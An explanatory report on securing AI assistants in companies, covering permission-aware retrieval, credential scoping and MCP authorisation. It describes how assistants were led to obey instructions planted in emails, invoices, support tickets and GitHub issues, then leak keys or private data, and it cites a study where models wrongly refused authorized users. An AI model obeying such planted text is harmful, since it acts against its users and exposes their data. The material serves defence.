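In July 2025, the email security company Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious instructions hidden in harmless-looking emails. It published a fuller account on 7 October 2026, which *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises. The company had analysed a phishing campaign in which one message targeted both an employee and her AI assistant.

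The email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past reputation filters. It carried a password-protected attachment, which mail scanners have trouble inspecting, and supplied the password to the employee. It also contained hidden text meant for the assistant. If the employee ignored the email and later asked for a summary of her inbox, the hidden text could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent.

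In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email instructed the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker.

Neither attack needs the assistant to send anything out, because the employee carries out the last step herself.

Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the product prepares the email. A program that converts the message to plain text may remove an instruction in a code comment but keep one in invisible type, and the model then has no indication that the employee couldn't see that instruction.

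Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The one available figure comes from Sublime Security, another vendor, which found hidden text aimed at AI mail filters in less than 1% of the traffic it saw. In two of these campaigns, described in Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, scammers padded their emails with invisible passages from Adidas newsletters and an online novel so that a filter would mistake the messages for marketing or fiction. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but the passages gave the model no instructions, so the figure can't serve as a rate for planted instructions in mail.

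### Tools for sale, and confirmed thefts

Criminals have started to sell software for these attacks. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email-security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

Planting instructions in a calendar invitation has an advantage over ordinary phishing because some calendars add invitations automatically. An assistant that summarises the week may therefore read the planted text before the employee has accepted or even noticed the meeting. In Proofpoint's example, the instructions were to upload data to the attacker's site and then delete the planted text.

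An advertisement shows that a seller expects buyers but gives little evidence that the product works. One of the PDFs held its instruction in a part of the file that an assistant might never process. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale.

Nearly all the evidence is about attempts. The web studies counted text on pages and the phishing reports examined messages, but neither establishes that anyone lost data or money. Yaniv Miron, a researcher at Proofpoint, acknowledged that most reporting so far came from research and speculation, with little observed exploitation (quoted in Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Vendors have a commercial reason to stress the threat, so I give more weight to admissions like this one than to their forecasts that attacks will soon increase.

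Assistants may be vulnerable to theft despite the lack of confirmed cases. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people directly still works so well.

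## How is retrieval kept to documents the user may read?

An assistant can expose private files even when no one is attacking it. Suppose the company builds one index of its whole shared drive. The indexing software runs under a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, and the company lets that account read every file so that the index is complete. The index therefore includes the manager's leave spreadsheet, which lists medical reasons. If a colleague asks who is away next month, rows from the spreadsheet closely match her question and are added to the model's context. The drive's permissions would have stopped her from opening the file, but the assistant searched its own copy without checking those permissions.

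Users may receive restricted information without seeking it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a junior developer who asks a project-management assistant about financial risks and gets text from a restricted file about salaries. In an example from *RAG & RBAC integration*, by the search company Elastic, an engineer asks a staff chatbot about pay and receives details meant for managers. Elastic solves this by putting the restricted files in a second index that only managers can query.

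A developer can cause the same failure by leaving out of a request the token that identifies the user. Azure AI Search is a Microsoft service that companies use to build their own search tools. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, two preview versions from 2025 returned every document to an application that presented the service's own key, even without a user's token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a request without the token now returns only documents that are open to everyone.

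### Why an instruction to keep secrets is not access control

One shortcut is to describe the user's permissions in the model's instructions and tell it to withhold everything else. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They defined four roles, ranging from full access to very little, for each database in two public test sets, Spider and BIRD. Given a role's permissions and a question, the model had to write a database query, or refuse if the question needed a table or column that the role couldn't see. In a second design, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions.

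The table gives the share of forbidden questions that got through when the models had no worked examples to follow.

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, with checker | BIRD, one step | BIRD, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8% | 13% | 6% | 5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 42% | 12% | 17% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 16% | 39% | 13% |

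The checker usually improved results, though it made DeepSeek's results on Spider worse. The models also refused to answer some authorized users. On BIRD, between 35% and 50% of refusals were mistakes in the one-step design, compared with about 23% with the checker. Longer and more complex policies made every design less reliable.

These models are small or old, and current ones would probably do better. But there is little reason to use a model for this decision if an ordinary program can make it. Klisura and colleagues used such a program to produce the correct decisions against which they scored the models. It compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions.

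Training a model on an organisation's roles doesn't remove the problem either. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), the trained models rejected outsiders and made-up roles almost every time but caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches. Most cases inside a company are subtle, because most people asking are employees with some access.

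*PrivacyBench* (2025) tested assistants that rely on the model to withhold secrets found by retrieval. Searches returned documents containing a user's secrets 62.8% of the time. Without any privacy instructions, the assistants disclosed a secret in 15.8% of the conversations that probed for one. GPT-5-Nano averaged 6.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26.6% when the questioner asked directly. A model can't disclose text that never enters its context, so the permission check belongs in the retrieval software.

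### Oversharing

A permission check does not protect a document whose permissions are too broad. Suppose the manager shared the leave spreadsheet through a link that works for everyone in the company, because this was quicker than naming the three people who needed it. For two years nobody else opened it, because nobody else had reason to browse its folder. An assistant that searches by meaning can find it in a second, and the permission check passes because the file is open to all staff.

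This problem, known as oversharing, is older than language models. Drawing on experience with company search engines, OpenSource Connections' *A reality check for LLMs* warns that a new search tool can reveal holes in a company's permissions, and recommends testing before launch. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, notes that in many organisations employees may have access to all stored documents. It adds that people put personal details in files without realising that a RAG system will later index them.

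Microsoft sells several controls that limit what Copilot can find. According to Microsoft, Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search but leaves its permissions unchanged, so the files are harder to find but anyone who already had access can still open them. Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot's company-wide search to a list of approved sites. Microsoft calls it a temporary measure to use while administrators review permissions.

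The lasting fix is to correct the permissions. Administrators can run reports to find sites with widely shared or sensitive content, and they can make new links work only for named people by default. This is slow work. Someone has to know which files were meant to be private, and software can't infer that from a link a manager created on purpose.

### Who may read what

Once the permissions are right, the system can use them to define a correct search result. Let allow(u, d) be true if user u may read item d. For a question q, permission-aware retrieval returns:

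R(q, u) = the k items with the highest similarity(q, d), among all d for which allow(u, d) is true

Under the definition, retrieval returns the best ten items that the employee may read. Taking the best ten items overall and then removing the ones she may not read can leave her with far fewer than ten.

The simplest way to record allow(u, d) is an access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups that may read or change an item. ACLs become hard to maintain when many people change jobs, so companies usually add rules.

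Role-based rules give permissions to a job instead of a person. For example, anyone with the human resources role may read the leave spreadsheet, and a person with several roles may read whatever any of them allows. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) note in *HoneyBee* that a large company may have tens of thousands of users but only tens or hundreds of roles, which also tend to change less often.

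Attribute-based rules compare facts about the person, the item and the situation. For example, a manager may read a leave record if it belongs to her department and she is using a company laptop.

Relationship-based rules grant access according to links between people and items. In an example from OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, Anne owns an engineering folder and Beth may view it. Both can read every document inside, because documents inherit the folder's viewers. Carl has access to only one document, the roadmap. If a search on Carl's behalf finds the roadmap and two other documents, the system must remove those two from the results.

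Access rules can be lost when software copies them from one system to another. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* explains that Azure AI Search applies the roles and access control lists of files in Microsoft's data-lake storage, but not attribute-based conditions. If a company relies on such a condition to narrow a role's access, a search could return documents that the original store would withhold.

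### Filtering before or after ranking

Filtering after ranking is the easiest method to add to an existing system. The software finds the ten best matches, checks each one and discards those the user is not allowed to read. Suppose an employee is allowed to read 2% of the items, and these are scattered at random among the results. The chance that she can read at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. More than four in five of her questions would return nothing, even though the index might contain thousands of files she is allowed to read.

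To get an average of ten readable results, the software has to fetch 10 / 0.02 = 500 candidates. It would still get fewer than ten about 46% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least ten, it would have to fetch roughly 780. OpenFGA advises fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed, which suits a user who may read a third to a half of the items. For this employee, fetching 20 to 30 candidates would yield an average of 0.4 to 0.6 readable results.

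Filtering afterwards does better than you would expect from the 2%, because real permissions aren't random. People mostly ask about their own work, so the best matches are often files they can read. Filtering does worst when the closest matches are all restricted, as when an engineer asks about pay. A public page on salary bands might rank fortieth, behind thirty-nine restricted files, and a system that fetched only the top ten would miss it.

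Filtering afterwards also means that forbidden text passes through the application. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) lists the method among common pitfalls for this reason. OpenFGA accepts it as long as the check happens before any text reaches the model. Which view is right depends on how far the company trusts the application, since a bug or a careless log entry could expose the forbidden text.

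*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, cites Namboothiri's (2026) finding that systems of this kind exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. A high figure is unsurprising, because for the employee with 2% access, nearly every unfiltered top ten contains something she may not read. If a filter removes those items before they reach the model, they don't reach the user either, so 86.1% isn't necessarily the rate at which answers reveal unauthorised text.

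Sometimes even the existence of a document is confidential. OpenSource Connections gives the example of a board's plan to move the company to smaller premises in another city. If an assistant tells an employee that it has hidden three results about an office move, she can infer that a move is being considered.

The alternative is to filter before ranking, so that the search considers only items the user may read. The software can fetch a list of those items and restrict the search to them, which OpenFGA recommends when the list is fairly short. It can also store the permitted users and groups with each chunk and match them against the person asking. Either way, the user gets a full ten results if ten permitted items exist.

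Restricting a search to permitted documents is difficult because most large indexes don't compare a question with every chunk. They link each chunk's vector to a few similar ones, and the search follows these links towards the question's vector, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. The links span the whole collection, so if the search skips forbidden vectors, the permitted ones may no longer connect to each other, and the search can miss good results.

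One remedy is to search more widely. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, define an inflation factor for this:

λ = (items in the index) / (items in the index that the user may read), rounded up

The candidate list has to grow by this factor to keep the results equally complete. For an employee who may read 2% of the documents, λ is 50, so a search that normally keeps 100 candidates has to keep 5,000. If the share is small enough, the search has to scan the whole index.

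### What separate indexes cost

A company can avoid the wide search by building a separate index for each role, containing only the documents that role may read. This takes more storage, because a document that several roles may read is stored in each of their indexes. Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off on a million Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 simulated users, 100 roles and four patterns of permissions. Storage is measured relative to a single shared index.

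| Permission pattern | Share a user may read, on average | Storage, one index per role | Storage, one index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× |
| Enterprise, up to 3 roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× |
| Enterprise, up to 9 roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× |

Keeping a separate index for every combination of roles gave the fastest searches, but they were only slightly faster than with one index per role. That small gain is hard to justify at 134 times the storage.

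Zhong and colleagues built HoneyBee, which groups roles that share many documents and copies only some of the data. They compared it with a shared index filtered after the search, tuning both to find 95% of the correct top ten results. With hierarchical permissions, HoneyBee answered six times as fast as the shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage, because the roles did not overlap in a regular way. When users had up to nine roles each, even a separate index for each role was barely faster than filtering after the search.

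Filtering after ranking is therefore reasonable for people who may read much of the collection. Han and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest using both methods, with separate indexes for users who may read little and a shared, filtered index for users who may read a lot. Their design was 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee in tests on three datasets, so filtering before ranking has quickly become faster. However, both papers used simulated permissions, which are less messy than real ones.

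### Asking the source system

A third approach is for the assistant to make a live call to the system that holds the files, which applies its own rules, so the assistant keeps no copy of the permissions. Microsoft recommends this for companies that need SharePoint's full permission model, including its labels. Permission changes take effect as soon as the source applies them. However, each question has to wait for the source to respond, and the quality of the source's own search limits the quality of the answer. The assistant must also prove which user it is acting for, which depends on the credentials it uses.

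Some products combine the methods. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes how Amazon's managed RAG service does this for SharePoint files. The service first filters files by the permissions it last copied from SharePoint, then checks the remaining candidates with SharePoint before returning them. If an administrator revokes someone's access, the service normally detects the change within about two minutes.

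The live check can only remove results, so if an administrator gives the employee access to a file, the first filter still excludes it until the next copy. The service also omits documents silently when a check fails, so she cannot tell an expired certificate from a lack of relevant files. This protects the documents, but the assistant may tell her that no policy exists. Glean, a company that sells permission-aware search, instructs developers to have the assistant say that it found nothing instead of answering from the model's general knowledge.

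AWS also warns that its filter is not a security boundary. The service accepts whatever email address the application sends and cannot verify it. If a bug makes the application send a director's address with an intern's question, the intern gets results filtered by the director's permissions.

### When copied permissions go stale

Any index that stores its own copy of the permissions can fall behind the source. If the software updates the copy once a night and people lose access at random times of day, a former member of a project can still search its files for twelve hours on average and a day at most. The Microsoft engineering team reports that its customer accepted such a delay after weighing how sensitive the documents were. The team suggests more frequent updates for sensitive files, or having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change.

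Inherited permissions can stay wrong for much longer. In SharePoint, a file normally takes its permissions from its folder, and the folder takes them from the site. The May 2026 preview of Azure AI Search picks up changes to a file's own permissions the next time the indexing software runs, but not changes to the folder's or site's permissions. If an administrator removes a contractor's access to a folder, the contractor can still find every file in it through the index until someone requests a refresh of the permissions. Earlier previews recorded permissions only when they first indexed a file.

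When a document is shared with a group, such as human resources, the index can store a list of the group's members, or it can store only the group's identifier and the system can look up the user's groups when she asks a question. With a stored list, someone who leaves the group keeps her access until the next update. Azure AI Search looks up memberships when the user asks, so a departure takes effect without re-indexing.

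The copy can also be incomplete. Every chunk of a document needs its own record of who may read it. Azure AI Search handles up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that. It doesn't support links that work for everyone in the company, so an employee who has access only through such a link probably won't find the file through the index. This hides the manager's overshared spreadsheet, but it would also hide a useful guide shared the same way.

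### Caches, logs and summaries

Text loses its original permissions whenever software copies it somewhere else. A system may save time by storing answers in a cache and reusing them for similar questions. If a colleague asks the same question about staff absences as the manager and gets the stored answer, the colleague sees the medical reasons without any search. The cache has to keep answers separate for people with different permissions.

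Logs are harder to limit, because security staff need them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends recording the user, the question and each document retrieved, so that staff can spot retrievals that broke the rules. The same records can reveal people who ask unusually broad questions to retrieve as many documents as possible. But a log entry showing that a director asked for the redundancy plan is itself sensitive. *RAG Security (2)*, a blog post by arinyaho, therefore recommends restricting access to logs, deleting them on a schedule and keeping totals instead of individual records where possible.

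A summary can combine documents that different people are allowed to read. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where every member can read the reply. According to Microsoft, it checks the permissions of the person who asked but not those of everyone else in the channel. It can therefore summarise a file that some members aren't allowed to open. Microsoft warns the questioner of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. A stricter design would use only documents that every member is allowed to read, but in a large channel that might leave very few.

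The embeddings need protection too. Someone who steals them and has access to the same embedding model can test guesses about the documents. For example, the thief can embed the sentence "Maria is on sick leave after surgery" and check whether any stored vector is very close to it. A near match suggests that the index contains something similar. Many systems also store each chunk's text next to its embedding, so the thief may not need to guess. *SoK* lists poorly configured databases that expose either the text or the embeddings as an overlooked risk, and recommends giving embeddings the same access controls as the documents.

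### Sensitivity labels and the Copilot bug

Permissions determine who may open a file. A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", records how people and software should treat the file's contents. In Microsoft 365, a label can also encrypt the file and set separate rights to view it and to copy text from it. Copilot summarises an encrypted file only if the user has the right to copy. A user who can only view the file can still get a link to it from Copilot.

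A company can go further with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that stops software from using or sending certain data. For example, the policy can stop Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential", even for users who are allowed to read it. When Copilot creates a new document from labelled files, the document receives the strictest of their labels, which addresses part of the problem with summaries.

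Labels also have gaps. A label on a Teams channel or SharePoint site doesn't pass to the items inside it, and Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. An index can also hold old labels. Microsoft notes that Azure AI Search applies labels as they were when the indexing software last ran. Instead of using labels, some systems judge from the wording whether something is confidential, but the filters that *Protection Is Not One Event* surveys are unreliable. In one study it cites, a company's confidentiality filter caught only 74% of what it should have when the question didn't name the project.

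In early 2026, a bug caused Copilot Chat to use emails with a confidential label, although customers' data loss prevention (DLP) policies forbade it. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the advisory of 3 February (CW1226324), in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to work correctly. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and later confirmed that it had reached business customers worldwide.

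Copilot returned confidential emails from a user's own folders to that same user, so the permission check worked but the label policy failed. These details support Microsoft's statement to Neowin that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Some of the coverage made it sound like a breach between users, including Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, which called it a massive violation of privacy.

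That failure still matters. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably included earlier replies in the thread, so other people's words were probably exposed to Copilot too. A user could also have pasted Copilot's summary into a document for a wider audience without noticing where it came from. A working policy would also have kept the confidential emails out of reach of an attack like EchoLeak.

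The bug was also easy to test for. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a message but couldn't disclose the contents. Since every email a user sends normally lands in Sent Items, the same test before release would probably have caught the problem. Companies that depend on labels can run the test themselves, ideally in each folder and after each major update. Copilot's reply also confirmed that the message existed, which is harmless if the user wrote it but would be a leak if the message were about the board's relocation plan.

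Copilot's label policy also did not cover every location where people store Office files. On 19 February, Microsoft announced that it would extend the policy to all of them, according to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026).

### What permissions cannot stop

Every method here computes allow(u, d) from the reader and the item, sometimes with a few facts about the situation, but none checks whether the model should follow instructions in the item. For an email from a stranger, allow(u, d) is true because the employee may read her own mail. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem with company files, where an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a document that everyone may read, and the model may then carry them out with the access of whoever asked the question.

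## What happens when the model queries databases and services with its own credentials?

A document search returns a handful of ranked passages, and a permission filter can check each one against the person asking. A live database query works differently. Suppose an employee asks how many days of parental leave she has left. The answer is a number in a table, so the model writes a request in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

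`SELECT days_left FROM parental_leave WHERE employee_id = 417`

The database runs whatever request it receives. If the model leaves off the last condition, the database returns a row for every employee, because it doesn't rank the rows and keep only the best ten. It also has no record of who typed the question. It receives only the connecting program's credential (a password, key or token) and returns any requested data that credential may read.

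The same connection may also allow changes, because SQL has commands that add, alter and delete rows. Answering the leave question requires reading only one row, but a badly written query or a planted instruction can use any operation the credential permits. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs, so here the credential would permit as little as possible beyond reading that row.

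### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler could also write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file.

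One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks that access. The compiler had some permissions from Tymshare and others from the user, and it had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

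Patches didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to its own directory, but some users had good reasons to put files there. Tymshare then let programs declare which of two authorities they were using, and soon found that some needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorise a program to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and each user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from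 ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of a program free from these attacks.

A language model is easier to confuse than a compiler because someone who plants an instruction can choose the operation, the data and the destination, while Hardy's user could choose only a file name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents for this reason. Most current products still give the model a credential and let the model decide how to use it, as two cases from 2025 illustrate.

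### The Supabase case

Supabase provides databases for apps. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security company General Analysis, which demonstrated the attack on an app with a support desk. The app relied on row-level security, in which the database checks a rule for every row before returning or changing it. For example, a rule might let a customer read a message only if it belongs to her own ticket.

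Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes a system in which customers could only create their own tickets and messages, while support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, which connected through Supabase's MCP server with a credential called `service_role`. The database exempts that credential from row-level security.

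In the demonstration, the attacker files a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. Later the developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets. The assistant reads the attacker's ticket, queries a private table of integration tokens (keys for logging in to other services) and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker then reads the keys on the ordinary support page.

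The developer's request needed only permission to read tickets and their messages, but the credential allowed the assistant to read and write every table. Neither the customer nor the support staff could have opened the table of keys, but the customer's text reached an assistant that could.

Supabase had already responded by the time the case drew attention in July 2025. One of its engineers wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that a few weeks earlier the company had begun to recommend read-only access and to wrap query results in warnings to the model. The engineer reported that the published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models, but said the changes reduced the risk of prompt injection without solving it. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

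In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase conceded that the warnings, along with experiments with classifiers, "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The company advised developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data, the live data of a running app. It added that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and it rejected the idea that MCP bypasses row-level security. The last claim is narrowly correct, because the database applied its rules as designed, but those rules exempt `service_role` and so don't protect a developer whose assistant uses that credential.

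### The GitHub case

GitHub's connector allowed a similar attack. Invariant Labs, which discovered the vulnerability, describes it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). In the report's example, a user has one public repository and several private ones. The researchers wrote instructions into an issue they filed on the public repository. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

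The assistant read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Invariant Labs had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

This task needed only read access to the issues of one public repository. The connector could also publish, and it could reach private repositories because, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it works on the user's account. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each action by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

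GitHub already let users limit a token to one repository, as a commenter in the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited* pointed out. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for many tasks and proposes limiting an assistant to one repository per session instead. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a public issue can't then open a private repository, but it also can't copy a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces rules like this.

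Invariant Labs also argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, because the server's code was working correctly. GitHub (2025) announced a partial defence in August, which scans the connector's traffic to and from public repositories for credentials. It might have caught keys like those in the Supabase case, but it would probably have missed a salary or a plan to emigrate, since neither looks like a credential.

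### Whose permissions the assistant uses

A company can connect an assistant to a database through a shared service account, which has the same rights whoever is asking. Alternatively, the assistant can use delegated access, in which it acts on behalf of the person who signed in. Its access is then the overlap between what the token allows and what that person may do:

access(u) = scopes(token) ∩ rights(u)

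A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as permission to read files. If a token allows access to all personnel records but the employee may see only her own, the assistant can see only hers.

Row-level security can enforce this limit inside the database. Suppose the leave table has 2,000 rows, one per employee, and the model writes a query without the condition that selects employee 417. The query returns all 2,000 rows if it runs through a shared service account with full access, but only one if it runs with delegated access and a rule that employees may read only their own row. In effect, the database adds the missing condition, and neither the wording of the question nor a planted instruction can remove it.

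Delegated access protects employees' data from each other, but it would not have prevented the GitHub leak, because the connector was already acting for the user and everything it leaked was the user's own. Connecting the workspace app Notion carries the same risk. Notion's *Security best practices* warns that a connected assistant can reach any content the user can. The company or the user has to narrow the assistant's scopes, because the user's rights are meant to be broad.

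### Narrowing what a credential can do

Read-only access is the simplest restriction. It would have stopped the Supabase leak, because the assistant could have read the keys but not written them into the ticket. It removes one way for data to get out, but it doesn't change P(obeyed) in the earlier leak formula. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

A read-only restriction is safer when the database enforces it than when the connector does. Datadog Security Labs found that a Postgres connector Anthropic had published as a reference example, which was supposed to be read-only, let an assistant run arbitrary SQL. If the connector instead uses a database account without write permission, a bug in the connector can't add that permission. Supabase's read-only mode uses such an account and also disables tools that make other changes, such as deploying code.

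Developers have to make sure read-only mode is on. Supabase recommends it by default, and the connection address that its dashboard generates includes the setting. However, the address in the setup example in its code repository leaves it out, and a developer who copies that address gets write access to every project in the organisation.

Read-only access also doesn't limit which data the assistant can read. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a read-only SQL tool that runs with the privileges of whichever database user has logged in. If that user can read every table, the assistant can too, so the administrator also has to limit the account to particular tables.

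Short-lived tokens limit the damage if someone steals one, because the thief can use it only until it expires. They would not have stopped the Supabase leak, since the assistant used a valid credential during an ordinary session. But the leak could have been less damaging if the keys in the private table had expired after an hour, because the attacker would have had little time to use them.

Instead of letting the model write SQL, a developer can limit it to fixed queries, written in advance and offered as tools. In a "leave balance" tool, for example, the software takes the employee's number from her login, so the model can't look up anyone else's balance. Glama's *Supabase User MCP* describes a community project planned this way, with a short list of permitted calls, no master key and row-level security as the final check on access. The drawback is that the assistant can't answer questions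 nobody anticipated, and answering those is a large part of the appeal of letting it write SQL.

A company can also issue a separate credential for each task, such as one for reading tickets and another for changing the database's structure. This works only if the sessions are separate too, because an assistant that holds both credentials while it reads a hostile ticket can use either. One commenter on Hacker News suggested having one model read the tickets and another run the SQL, with ordinary code checking what passes between them. That is a choice about the design of the whole system.

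The table applies each control, on its own, to the Supabase case.

| Control | Would it have stopped the leak of keys? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Yes | The assistant could not have written to the ticket |
| Access to the ticket tables only | Yes | The assistant could not have read the keys |
| Access to one project only | No | The tickets and the keys were in the same project |
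| Short-lived token | No | The token was valid during the attack |
| Delegated access for the developer | No | The developer may read the keys |
| Delegated access for a support agent | Yes | Support staff may not read the keys |
| Row-level security with `service_role` | No | The database exempts this credential |
| Fixed query that lists tickets | Yes | The assistant could not have written its own SQL |
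| Separate credential and session for reading tickets | Yes | The credential would not have covered the keys |

Some of these controls would have protected the keys but not other customers' messages. A support agent is allowed to read every ticket and reply to any of them. An assistant with the agent's rights could copy one customer's messages into another customer's ticket without breaking any database rule. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the credential to the ticket the agent is working on, or remove the assistant's ability to post replies.

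### Why mail is harder to divide up

A database administrator can grant access to one table and not another. Mail services mostly divide permissions by action, such as reading or sending, and permission to read usually covers the whole mailbox. An employee who wants help finding a message about her leave therefore also gives the assistant access to her payslips, password-reset links and anything a stranger has sent her.

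A practical reason for this is that a mailbox doesn't keep messages about leave in a separate table. The relevant email could be in any folder, under any subject line, and the service can't identify in advance which messages will be needed to answer a question. Restricting an assistant to one folder is possible in principle, but it relies on the employee to file her mail consistently.

The maker of a connector can still limit what an assistant does with the mail it reads. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a Proton Mail connector with three modes. In the first, the assistant has no tool that can change mail or files. The second lets it file, label and draft messages, but leaves out the five tools that send mail. The third includes every tool.

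Considus removes the sending tools instead of having the connector refuse to run them, because a refusal becomes part of the conversation and an attacker can use a planted instruction to argue against it. An attacker can still trick an assistant in the second mode into writing a draft, but the draft stays in the mailbox until the employee sends it, so she has to check the text and recipients carefully first.

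For users who allow sending, the connector records where it saw each address and uses this to restrict where mail can go. The assistant may write to an address that appeared in the sender or recipient fields of a message, but not to one that appeared only in the text or an attachment. This blocks an instruction to forward invoices to an address in the body of an email, but not an instruction to reply to the sender, because the attacker's address is in the "From" field.

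The connector also requires the assistant to mark a message as confirmed before sending it. Considus calls this a "speed bump", because an assistant that has accepted a planted instruction can set the mark itself. The restriction on addresses is stronger because only the user can add exceptions, in a settings file that the assistant cannot access.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets rules for connecting assistants to services. Its latest revision appeared on 28 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server can comply with the protocol without asking for a login. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the assistant take their credentials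 from that computer's settings instead.

Servers reached over the web should use OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting a program limited access. The process works as follows:

1. The assistant's software, called the client, contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells it where to get one and, ideally, which scopes it needs.
2. The client opens a browser window, where the user signs in to an authorisation server and approves the request.
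3. The authorisation server issues a token for that particular MCP server, and the client includes it with every request.
4. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and was meant for it.

A server must reject tokens issued for other services and must not pass them on. Otherwise, a calendar server that received a token for the user's mail could read the mail, or forward the token to another service that would treat the request as the user's own. The July revision also adds checks on the authorisation server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client must now verify that server's identity whenever the response includes it. The Model Context Protocol also forbids clients to reuse their own login details with a different authorisation server.

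The protocol recommends least privilege but can't ensure it. A client should request only the scopes it needs, and ask the user for more if the server later refuses an operation. But each new request includes the earlier scopes, so a connection in regular use tends to accumulate permissions. If the server doesn't specify which scopes it needs at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the protocol, that list should be minimal, but the server's developer decides what it contains.

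A Supabase engineer announced plans for finer permissions in July 2025. But Supabase's later setup guide still told developers who register their own OAuth application to grant it write access to all available scopes, because the server did not support narrower ones. A connection like this can follow the protocol's token rules and still give the assistant far more access than its task needs.

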